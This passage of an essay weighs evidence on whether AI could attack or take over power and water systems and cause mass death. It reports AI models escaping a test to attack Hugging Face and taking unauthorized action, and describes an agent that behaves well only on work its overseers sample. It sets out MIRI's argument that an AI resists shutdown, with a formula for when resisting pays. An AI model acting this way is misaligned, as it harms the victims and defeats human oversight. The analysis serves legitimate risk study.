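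Booz Allen went further and connected AI models to real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios, navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and adapted when something blocked them. In one case the attack went from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also reports that the models manipulated physical equipment. This is the best evidence so far that AI can carry out the second task, and it shows that AI can at least begin the third. But an AI that can move a valve in a laboratory may not know how to use one to wreck a refinery. Booz Allen also sells cyber services to the government, so it has a financial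 interest in officials being alarmed by these results.

The study with the most attempts tested only planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study by the security company Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a given objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

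| Models in the Frenos study | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best performers | About 90 percent |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

Oddly, a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. Those three may have refused some of the requests, or they may plan industrial attacks badly. Frenos did not disclose which models it had tested, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. A successful plan could also fail as an attack, because it can be wrong about the machine it targets. Still, the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and Harry Thomas of Frenos told reporters that better software could have improved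 the results. Booz Allen saw a similar effect when it paired Claude Sonnet 5, 15th of 18 models in its ranking, with a cheap attack program. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

These results go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would nearly triple the length and the second would multiply it by nearly six. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, the tasks are self-contained exercises, and improvement on them does not necessarily mean an equal improvement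 in operating a waterworks that the model has broken into.

Companies can cut off attackers who use their models over the internet, but not those who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap is wider for some skills. In a test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none.

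In August 2026 OpenAI stated that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The statement is a sign of how fast the field has moved, since companies used to be able to show that their models were nowhere near such a threshold. But being unable to rule out an ability is different from having observed it, and the threshold concerns breaking into systems rather than causing physical damage.

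### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Booz Allen, a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and intruded into another company's live network, all without human direction. The Decoder instead describes an attempt that Hugging Face fended off with real effort and help from open-weight models. Both accounts could be right if the attack reached the network before Hugging Face stopped it.

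Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the ability should have surprised nobody, because expert assessments and hacking benchmarks already implied it. Mobile Europe reports that Anthropic's Claude also hacked three organizations during an evaluation. In AISI's own testing, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI said that it had tested the models in configurations that are not commercially available, and that it had no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

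These incidents matter for premise 2 because they show that AI models can attack a company without a human attacker directing them. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not want them to. This answers an objection to the loose version of the argument, that an AI system does nothing to a power company unless a criminal directs it to.

The incident is weak evidence about infrastructure. Hugging Face runs servers rather than industrial equipment, its staff know AI systems unusually well, and it recovered. If the models had broken into a water company's billing office instead, they would have completed only the easiest of the three tasks. Nobody knows what they would have done next, or whether they would have had any reason to look for the pumps.

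### Which attacks of 2026 used AI

News reports about attacks on utilities in 2026 often mention AI, but the evidence for its involvement varies a lot.

The best-documented case is the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to scout networks, build tools and move through office systems. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the attack and improved it during the intrusion. The attacker had been looking for data to steal. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target without being explicitly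 told to look for one. It then tried to guess the gateway's passwords and failed. The industrial security company Dragos, which examined the intrusion, found no evidence that the attacker ever saw the systems behind the gateway.

Attackers probably used AI against Siemens controllers in the United States. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others about AI-generated attack code aimed at controllers common in water, energy and chemical plants. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) more cautiously describes the script used against water systems as "apparent" AI output.

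AI is only suspected of playing a part in the four-day shutdown of a British power plant in July. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into the plant. The Center for AI Safety notes that experts thought it reasonably likely that the same group was behind the American and British attacks, though CISA had not named a culprit for the American ones. If different groups were responsible, little connects the British shutdown with AI.

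| Target | What the attackers achieved | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, winter 2025–26 | Entered the office network, failed at the gateway to the control system | Established |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August warning | Attacked controllers in several sectors | Probable |
| British power plant, July | Caused a four-day shutdown | Suspected |
| Internet-facing controllers in US water, energy and government sites, since March | Copied files and falsified operators' screens | None reported |
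| Israeli food producer, spring | Destroyed compressors | None reported |

Only one of the five cases certainly involved AI, and the attackers in that case did no physical harm. Nobody has reported any AI use in the case with the clearest physical harm. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from five cases, particularly since investigators can easily miss an AI system that an attacker used on their own computer. But citing the British shutdown or the ruined compressors as proof of what AI can do to infrastructure goes well beyond the evidence.

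### AI built for war

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the danger could come well before superintelligence. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations. They divide an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to carrying out the mission, and cite AI tools that can already perform each of the first six with little or no help. They concede that the last stage is the weakest link and that nobody has publicly shown such an agent in use. They think most of the remaining work is joining the parts together.

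They expect governments to aim these agents at infrastructure, because threatening a country's electricity, fuel or water is a good way to coerce it. A small country that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates on its own if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the network. Fear of falling behind would then push governments to field such systems before testing them properly.

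Dubber and Lazar think such an agent could become a catastrophe mainly because it could copy itself. A rogue cyber agent could spread copies, or pieces of itself, across computers in many countries and replace the ones that defenders find, whereas a rogue drone runs out of fuel and ammunition. They admit that a large model split over distant machines would run slowly and need a lot of bandwidth, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

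They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle. Network traffic, they say, is orderly and labeled, so software can handle it more easily than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting to anything. Defenders might not notice such large files being moved, they argue, because thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes undetected. They also argue that a ban would be hard to verify, because a country's hacking methods become useless once it reveals them.

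Later events support the first half of this argument. Booz Allen reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous hacking systems against several government organizations in an Asian country.

The second half of the argument is less convincing. Dubber and Lazar's example is an agent that wipes an electoral commission's servers eight days before a vote, which is an attack on office computers. The reply about orderly traffic doesn't show how an agent would cause physical damage either. An agent can learn from a message's labels which controller the message is for, but not whether the compressor behind that controller will survive the command. WannaCry is also a mixed precedent, because it disrupted hospitals across England without significantly changing the health service's total activity that week. An agent that nobody can delete from the internet would be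 a serious nuisance for decades and would get many chances to try again, but it would still have to solve the Triton developers' problem at each plant it wanted to wreck.

Their definition of catastrophe is also modest. They cite the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, as near its lower end. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think mass death on a national scale is unlikely.

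### Why a break-in might stop short of control

Skeptics point out that equipment differs from site to site. A program that opens the breakers at one substation may do nothing at the next, where another company made the controllers and a local contractor programmed them. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another by the same manufacturer. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, very little compared with a specialist's salary, so differences between models protect a utility less than they used to. The attack left the controller permanently unusable, which would be enough for someone who wanted to stop a pump, but someone who wanted to control the pump would have to start again.

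People had begun to get around this obstacle without AI. Dragos dates PIPEDREAM, the first reusable framework for attacking industrial systems, to 2021. Many sites also use the same brand of controller, which is why a single warning about Siemens equipment applied to several sectors. But each controller's program still depends on what the site uses the controller for, so it is much easier to build an attack that shuts down a thousand controllers than one that operates them.

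Another objection is that some equipment is offline, so an AI can't reach it over a network. Where this is true it is an excellent defense, but operators overestimate how often it is true. The group behind the attacks on American controllers since March 2026, which US agencies believe has links to Iran, didn't need a software flaw. It installed the manufacturer's ordinary configuration program and connected to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, a summary of Dragos' annual review, says the era of the "air gap" is over. That is too strong, and Dragos has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security for these systems. Still, ZionSiphon's one working component was the part that spreads by USB stick, so at least some attackers are also trying to reach machines with no connection. A partial defense can be simple, since good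 passwords on one gateway were enough to stop Claude in Monterrey.

The strongest objection, I think, is that attackers need to understand physical processes, but AI may weaken this objection faster than any other. Help Net Security argues that for twenty years a lack of engineering knowledge has kept most industrial attacks from being more than a nuisance, because attackers generally had no time to learn a trade like refrigeration. Language models are trained on the textbooks, and in Monterrey one explained an industrial gateway to someone who had not known it was there. Kaspersky's researchers add that industrial companies are entering their own technical problems into public models, and expect attackers to use that knowledge eventually. Human attackers are also studying the machinery more closely. The Dragos review, which covers 26 groups that target industrial systems, reports that attackers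 in 2025 were mapping physical control loops, whereas earlier intruders had mostly broken in and waited.

An AI system would need more than general knowledge to destroy a particular compressor. It would need the drawings for that plant, the settings of its protective devices and some idea of how the operators would respond to changes in the readings. It might steal the drawings, but it could not easily rehearse the attack. The Triton attackers accidentally triggered a shutdown at the plant they had broken into, which led to the discovery of their malware. A very capable system might simulate the plant well enough to avoid such mistakes, but the published tests have not measured that.

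Defenders have AI too. Hugging Face used AI models to fight off its intruder, and the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a protection team of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Defenders also benefit from the clumsiness of AI attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI systems on realistic networks published in June, found that they missed hidden ways in, struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure. Both findings predate the best current models.

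Defense may be harder for an AI than attack, because an attacker knows when it has taken over a computer, while a defender cannot tell how many traces of an attack it has missed. Security Today (2026) reports a study by the security company Simbian in which models searched records for such traces. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46 percent of the evidence for each type of attacker behavior, and no model earned a passing score. The exact figure matters little, because Simbian sells defensive AI and better models have appeared since.

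I worry more about who the defenders are. Many utilities are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt the service they are trying to protect. Sabin adds that even a failed attack can disrupt an industrial system. In August 2026 the leading AI companies signed an open letter urging AI companies to give defenders their best models during major incidents, along with funding and training. Axios noted that the signatories did not commit to deadlines or specific investments. A water company with two technicians will not defend itself as Hugging Face did unless someone else pays.

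### One site and many

Given these tests and incidents, an AI system could probably disrupt a poorly defended utility, but the argument depends on a much larger attack. A region of 50 million people gets its electricity and water from a very large number of sites, and an attacker would have to bring down enough of them at once to overwhelm the repair crews.

When an attack must succeed at several sites, an AI system's reliability at each one matters far more than a single test suggests. Weiss and Weiss reported an official finding that the loss of nine critical transformers, in the right combination, could black out the United States. Suppose an AI system attacks each of the nine sites once, and its chance of success at each is independent of the others. With a 30 percent chance at each site, as in the Cooling Tower result, the chance of succeeding at all nine is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000.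 With a 90 percent chance, it is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured AI success rates against real substations. Real sites are also not independent, since they might all share the same flaw, or an alarm at one might alert operators at the rest. But AI systems have been improving across the range from 30 to 90 percent.

People can disrupt infrastructure at a single place without AI. In January 2026, arsonists set fire to high-voltage cables on a bridge over a canal in Berlin. About 45,000 households lost power in freezing weather, some of them for more than four days. By comparison, the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 lasted a few hours. No 2026 attack in which AI use is established or probable is known to have cut off nearly as many people as the Berlin fire did.

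I think AI adds little to the danger that arson already poses to a single town. But an arsonist has to travel to each cable and risks arrest every time, while a program that works at one site can try a thousand others the same night. Fire does more lasting damage, though. Operators can sometimes restart a hacked plant within days, but the crews in Berlin had to install replacement cable before they could restore power.

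## Whether people will hand infrastructure over to AI

Delegation, the other half of premise 2, gets an AI past most of the obstacles that stopped the attackers in Monterrey and Saudi Arabia. A hacker who wants to run a town's pumps has to get through the office network, cross to the control network and learn how the plant works. A town that buys an AI system to run its pumps gives the system a login, the plant's drawings and a technician who answers its questions. Delegation alone is not control in the full sense, because the town has not agreed to let the software lock its operators out.

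### From advice to acting alone

Suppose the town's new software detects that electricity is cheap at two in the morning. The town could give the software any of four levels of authority.

1. Advice: the software suggests filling the tower at two, and an operator decides whether to start the pump.
2. Action with approval: the software prepares the command, but the pump does not start until an operator agrees.
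3. Action with supervision: the software starts the pump, and an operator watches and can stop it.
4. Action alone: the software starts the pump, and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene in time.

A utility may be further down this list than its manuals suggest. An operator who approves two hundred commands a shift and has never found a bad one may stop reading them. The software then acts without human review, although the records show that a person approved each command.

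A system isn't dangerous just because it acts alone. The controller in the pump house has acted alone for years, but it can only start and stop one pump at a fixed water level. The argument depends on a system having both broad authority and enough capability to use it in ways nobody planned.

### What AI does in infrastructure now

People use "AI" for several technologies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American agency CISA and partners in the US and six other countries, distinguishes them. The oldest kind follows rules that engineers wrote, as a pump controller does. Machine learning systems learn patterns from data, for example to predict when a generator will fail. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, handle a wide range of tasks, and developers build AI agents on top of them. CISA counts even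 rule-based systems as AI in a broad sense, so it can be true that AI has run the power grid for decades without anyone having handed the grid to a large general model.

Electricity grids use all three. Relays cut off some customers automatically when the grid's frequency drops too far, because a person would react too slowly. They did so in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 but didn't prevent the blackout. Operators mostly use machine learning for advice. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies that must follow EU law, describes a system that warns a control center of a coming outage and leaves the operator to decide whether to switch loads. Another example on the page forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes, under a worker's supervision.

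For water supply, the same page lists AI pressure sensors and a system that predicts when sewage will overflow and affect drinking water. A sensor only measures, but if its reading goes straight to a controller, a wrong reading can start or stop a pump without a person checking it. CISA also reports that some modern controllers run small trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. These models can act without approval, but each does only one job.

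Freight companies have delegated more. In July 2025, Amazon announced that a generative AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate its warehouse robots, which numbered about a million. That spring, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

Hospitals have let machines run life support, in the narrow medical sense, for years. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided, and some ventilators adjust themselves. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, measures the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out and the oxygen in the blood, then changes the settings to keep both within a target range. Staff can override it. An implanted defibrillator goes further and shocks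 a failing heart without human approval. Both use an older kind of automatic control, built on rules about physiology. A fault in one machine could kill the patient it treats, but mass death this way would require the same fault in a huge number of machines, and only a small fraction of any population depends on them.

| System | Technology | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Outage warnings in a grid control center | Machine learning | Advice |
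| Maintenance predictions for generators and pipelines | Machine learning | Advice |
| Language models in a utility's business office | Large general model | Mostly advice |
| Self-adjusting ventilator | Older automatic control | Action with supervision |
| Warehouse robot coordination | Large specialized model | Action with supervision or alone |
| Small models inside industrial controllers | Machine learning | Action alone, within one task |
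| Relays that disconnect customers | Older automatic control | Action alone, within one task |

The placements are approximate, since none of these organizations uses this scale and the two official documents don't count how many utilities use each system. Still, the pattern in the utilities and hospitals is fairly clear. The systems with the most authority over equipment have the narrowest abilities, while the general models are used in the office, typically on data that the utility has copied out of the control network. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions. But its description dates from December 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

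### Why competition could push utilities further

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that companies will give AI more authority whether or not they think it wise. A company can charge less if its AI agents work around the clock for less than its rivals pay their staff. Human approval takes time, so companies that insist on it fall behind, and even cautious managers eventually drop it. AI agents then become part of essential systems such as power grids, and people hesitate to switch them off because those systems depend on them. An AI might also help build a network so complicated that only AI can run it, even if neither people nor the AI intended that result.

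His precedents include Boeing, which was under pressure to update an aircraft quickly to compete with Airbus. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down on its own, without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software was simple automatic control, and American regulators had approved the aircraft. So competition can lead a company in a heavily regulated industry to delegate badly. But regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash, which gives some support to the view that people will notice bad delegation and reverse it.

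Hendrycks also compares the process to natural selection. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and some systems spread more than others. Over time, the traits that help a system spread become common, even if they are bad for people. How much this matters for infrastructure depends on what buyers can observe. A water company can easily see that new software cut its electricity bill by a tenth, but not how the software would behave in a flood that happens once in fifty years, so customers' choices do little to weed out software that would fail in one.

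The competition argument applies to some services more than others. Freight companies and electricity traders can lose business to a faster rival, but most households cannot choose another water company. If a waterworks delegates to AI, the reason is more likely to be that it is short of money or cannot hire operators. It could also acquire AI unintentionally when it replaces a broken controller. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

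Cyberattacks may push utilities to hand control to AI more strongly than competition does. If hackers use AI that crosses a network in minutes, a utility that waits for a technician to approve each countermeasure will respond too late. Hendrycks makes the same argument about armies, which may let AI retaliate because they fear a surprise attack. For utilities, CISA already lists autonomous defense of office and industrial systems as an example of what business networks handle. A defensive system that can cut a network link without human approval has some control over the plant, even if the owner doesn't describe it that way.

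### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a slower process across society. Its premise is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A power company needs engineers, and engineers can refuse an order they consider dangerous. If AI does the engineers' work, the company no longer has to listen to them. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their votes and purchases would have less influence in an economy that didn't need their labor. The losses would reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI staging a takeover.

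*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* treats this kind of gradual handover, in which AI systems replace people throughout the economy, politics and society, as one of several routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The handover would cause mass death only if the systems in charge also stopped keeping people alive.

One objection is that people can depend on a system without losing control of it. Everyone needs the electricity grid and hardly anyone understands it, yet voters can still change the laws that govern it. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that people still run the grid, and that their argument is about what happens when people no longer do. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test in advance. The best evidence would come from institutions that have already replaced most of their staff with AI, and no country's infrastructure is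 close to that.

### Lost skills and shared models

The loss of skills is easier to see. At first, an operator who has adjusted the chlorine dose by hand for years can tell when the software suggests an odd dose. After several years of accepting its suggestions, the operator is out of practice. Then the operator retires, and the replacement has never set a dose without the software. The manual switch still works, but nobody on the night shift knows how to set the dose by hand.

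CISA warns of this loss of manual skill, of operators misreading an AI system's output, and of false alarms, which distract operators and can cause further mistakes. It recommends training staff to check AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The guidance doesn't measure how quickly skills fade, so the size of the problem is unknown. Regular drills would probably help a lot, but a utility that bought AI because it was short of staff may not have people to spare for them.

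Towns that rely on the same AI model could all lose service at once. Suppose a hundred towns each have a 1 percent chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one town fails each year, and the others can send it water trucks and engineers. If all the towns use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still one town a year, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that all hundred fail together, with nobody nearby to help. A buyer who looked only at the software's average reliability would see no difference between the two cases.

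This is the common-mode failure that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, and it can happen without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. AI could make such failures broader because one general model can do many different jobs. Differences between plants slow down a hacker, but they would offer less protection if the same model had learned to operate all of them. Local limits on what the model may do would reduce the danger, as would a backup controller from another manufacturer.

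### A safety engineering method applied to AI

Engineers have methods for finding such weaknesses before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts one that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method, STPA, is based on STAMP, a theory of accidents that treats an organization and its machines as a set of control loops. In this theory, people have lost control whenever a system leaves its safe limits, even if they could still switch it off. This definition covers much more than the loss of control AI researchers usually worry about.

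The procedure has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could be unsafe: someone might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen.

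In the town, one such command would be "suspend the software and run the pump by hand." The operator might never give it because the screen looks normal, or might give it an hour too late, after the software has drained the tower. In both cases every component could be working as designed, which is why the method covers interactions between parts as well as broken parts.

Barrett and colleagues work through one hypothetical case in detail, though it doesn't involve infrastructure. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots, while human overseers check samples of its work and can change its instructions. In their analysis, the agency could miss a plot in several ways. The overseers might depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its mistakes. The agent might work out which messages they will sample and behave well only on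 those. It might also ignore an instruction because following it would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms, and the overseers might then make matters worse by forcing it to comply.

They also cite an earlier study that applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden flaws into software. The study found that STPA can identify causes a less structured analysis may miss. Neither case shows how often such failures happen.

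Barrett and colleagues' examples concern a control system with an AI component, which they distinguish from a general loss of control over frontier AI, the most advanced models. They call it an open question whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as humans, and say there can't yet be evidence that it would. They also leave out several cases, including AI that serves as an automated controller, groups of interacting AI agents, and people who deliberately subvert the system. AI in a pump house would be an automated controller, although an analyst could instead treat the whole waterworks, including the AI, as the system that people are trying to control.

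The engineer Nancy Leveson observed that safety controls tend to decay, which may be the most useful point for infrastructure. An organization goes years without an accident, concludes that it needs fewer precautions and drops some of them. Several weaknesses build up until an ordinary event exposes them all. Barrett and colleagues expect the same with AI, because people may mistake a lucky run for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

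### Caution and the current rules

The main reason to doubt that people will hand infrastructure over to AI is that utilities are among the most cautious organizations. They keep equipment for decades, and an engineer who poisons a town's water may go to prison. CISA also points out that AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks, may not work with old equipment, and may fail the strict safety certification that critical infrastructure requires. These are good reasons to expect a slow handover. Whether it will also stop at a safe point depends partly on the rules.

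American and allied agencies sensibly advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, to send data out to the AI rather than let it into the control network, and to keep a way of returning to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also say operators should be able to turn off AI features that a supplier has built in. But this guidance is voluntary, and it recommends limiting AI control, not banning it. The agencies admit that current international standards for AI are mostly about office systems, and they say it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

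The EU's AI Act is binding and much stricter for the systems it covers. A "high-risk" system must come with documentation, logs and human oversight, including a way to interrupt it. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the draft guidelines for this part of the Act, an AI system in infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must help to run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, or a utility that provides electricity, heat, gas or water. And its user must be an organization that the government has designated as critical. A small waterworks without that designation could use the same software without meeting the high-risk requirements.

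Under the first condition, systems that only optimize cost or efficiency do not count as safety components, and neither do systems that only provide cybersecurity. Software that ran the town's water tower nearly dry to save electricity might therefore escape the high-risk rules, because its purpose was not safety. The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction in the 15-minute grid forecast could mislead market participants, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still places the system outside the high-risk category because the link between the system and the harm is indirect. Other laws on water quality and grid reliability continue to apply, but they were not written with AI in mind.

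These boundaries could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's top court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the deadline for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and AI embedded in products has until August 2, 2028. McCann FitzGerald adds that infrastructure systems already in use by the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private utility that wants to avoid the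 rules therefore has a reason to install its AI before the 2027 deadline.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires far less. Anyone who uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. The policy is due only after the system is in operation, and the act sets no deadline for it and no penalty for failing to write one. A system is "critical" if it makes, or substantially contributes to, a "consequential decision," a term the act does not define. In Colorado's AI law, the same term refers to decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing, so it isn't obvious that a decision to start a pump would qualify.

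The bill was stronger when a state senator introduced it in January 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, it required AI-controlled infrastructure to have a shutdown capability that would let people retake control, and it required an annual review of the risk policy. The legislature removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. Most of the final act protects the right to own and use computers, which the government may restrict only where demonstrably necessary. Montana could probably still pass a shutdown rule, but the state would have to show that the rule meets that standard.

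Liability may restrain utilities more than any of these rules, because it applies to every utility that harms its customers. It works best against failures common enough for managers and insurers to expect. No utility could pay compensation for the deaths of a large share of its customers, so the fear of lawsuits gives it little extra reason to guard against a disaster on that scale. Liability could also start to favor delegation, because courts might treat a refusal to use AI as negligence if AI came to run waterworks more safely than people in ordinary conditions.

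## Why an AI in control might cause mass death

Premise 3 is that an AI running a region's water and electricity would use or neglect them in ways that kill people, although it might run them well for decades. People who accept this premise often have very different causes in mind. The AI might kill people because they could switch it off, or let them die because it is using their electricity for something else. It might also make a mistake, or someone who wants the deaths might order it to cause them.

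| Cause | Infrastructure example | Does it need a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | An AI keeps a region's power off so that nobody can organize to shut it down | Yes |
| Side effect | In a cold spell, an AI sends scarce power to data centers and disconnects homes | Almost always |
| Error | A model that sets the chlorine dose in hundreds of towns misreads a new type of sensor | No |
| Human direction | A government orders an AI to keep an enemy's waterworks shut all summer | No |

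An AI that let people freeze to death as a side effect would be acting against its user's intentions, unless its owner had told it to put computing before everything else.

The causes also differ in how hard the deaths are to stop. Software that mistakenly adds too much of a chemical to a town's water won't stop a technician from closing the valve, but an AI trying to keep the technician away might lock the door. The ample evidence that AI systems make mistakes is of little help in predicting whether one would keep killing while people tried to stop it.

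### From almost any goal to resisting shutdown

The usual argument that an AI might remove humans starts from two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out. One is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not care about people. The other is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them.

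*The Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on this to argue that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. The argument starts from the fact that AI is more useful if it can finish long tasks. Things keep going wrong in long tasks, so the AI has to anticipate obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behavior and stresses that it requires no humanlike desires or emotions. For example, the chess program Stockfish changes its plan as soon as its opponent blocks it, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

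If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the path is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. People could also stop the ball by switching the AI off or retraining it to do something else. An AI is therefore more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays on, keeps that goal and gains resources.

MIRI describes three ways this could kill everyone. A superintelligence might eliminate people because they could build a rival superintelligence, even if they were no threat themselves. It might take the air, water, food and sunlight that people live on. Or it might build self-replicating machinery so fast that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. In the terms used here, the first is removal and the other two are side effects. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the threat of a rival gives the AI a deadline it doesn't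 control, which might push it to act before it is ready.

A reason to avoid shutdown can be very weak, however. Let *p* be the chance that the AI achieves its goal if it stays on, *q* the chance that people achieve the goal anyway after switching it off, and *s* the chance that resisting works. Resisting also has a cost, *c*, measured as a loss in the chance of success, because it takes effort and may provoke people. An AI that cared only about its goal would resist if

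s × (p − q) > c.

Suppose the town's software has one task, to fill the water tower by morning. It succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the night shift, working by hand, would succeed 97 percent of the time. Resisting shutdown, even if certain to work, would raise the chance of success by only two percentage points, and a small drawback would cancel that gain. Now suppose the goal is to minimize the region's electricity costs forever, and the operators would drop this goal once they had switched the software off. Then *q*, the chance that the goal is met after a shutdown, is close to zero, and the software gains much more by resisting. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that MIRI's argument is strongest for open-ended goals that people would not pursue in the AI's place.

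Killing people is only one way for an AI to avoid shutdown. It could also hide, copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators that it is working well. MIRI replies that if a superintelligence had an easy way to eliminate every rival for good, it would probably take it. That may be true, but this would be easy only for an AI with an enormous advantage over everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that the essay effectively depends on a very fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With a slower takeoff, people might have years to study AI systems that were dangerous but not yet unbeatable.

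### LeCun's reply

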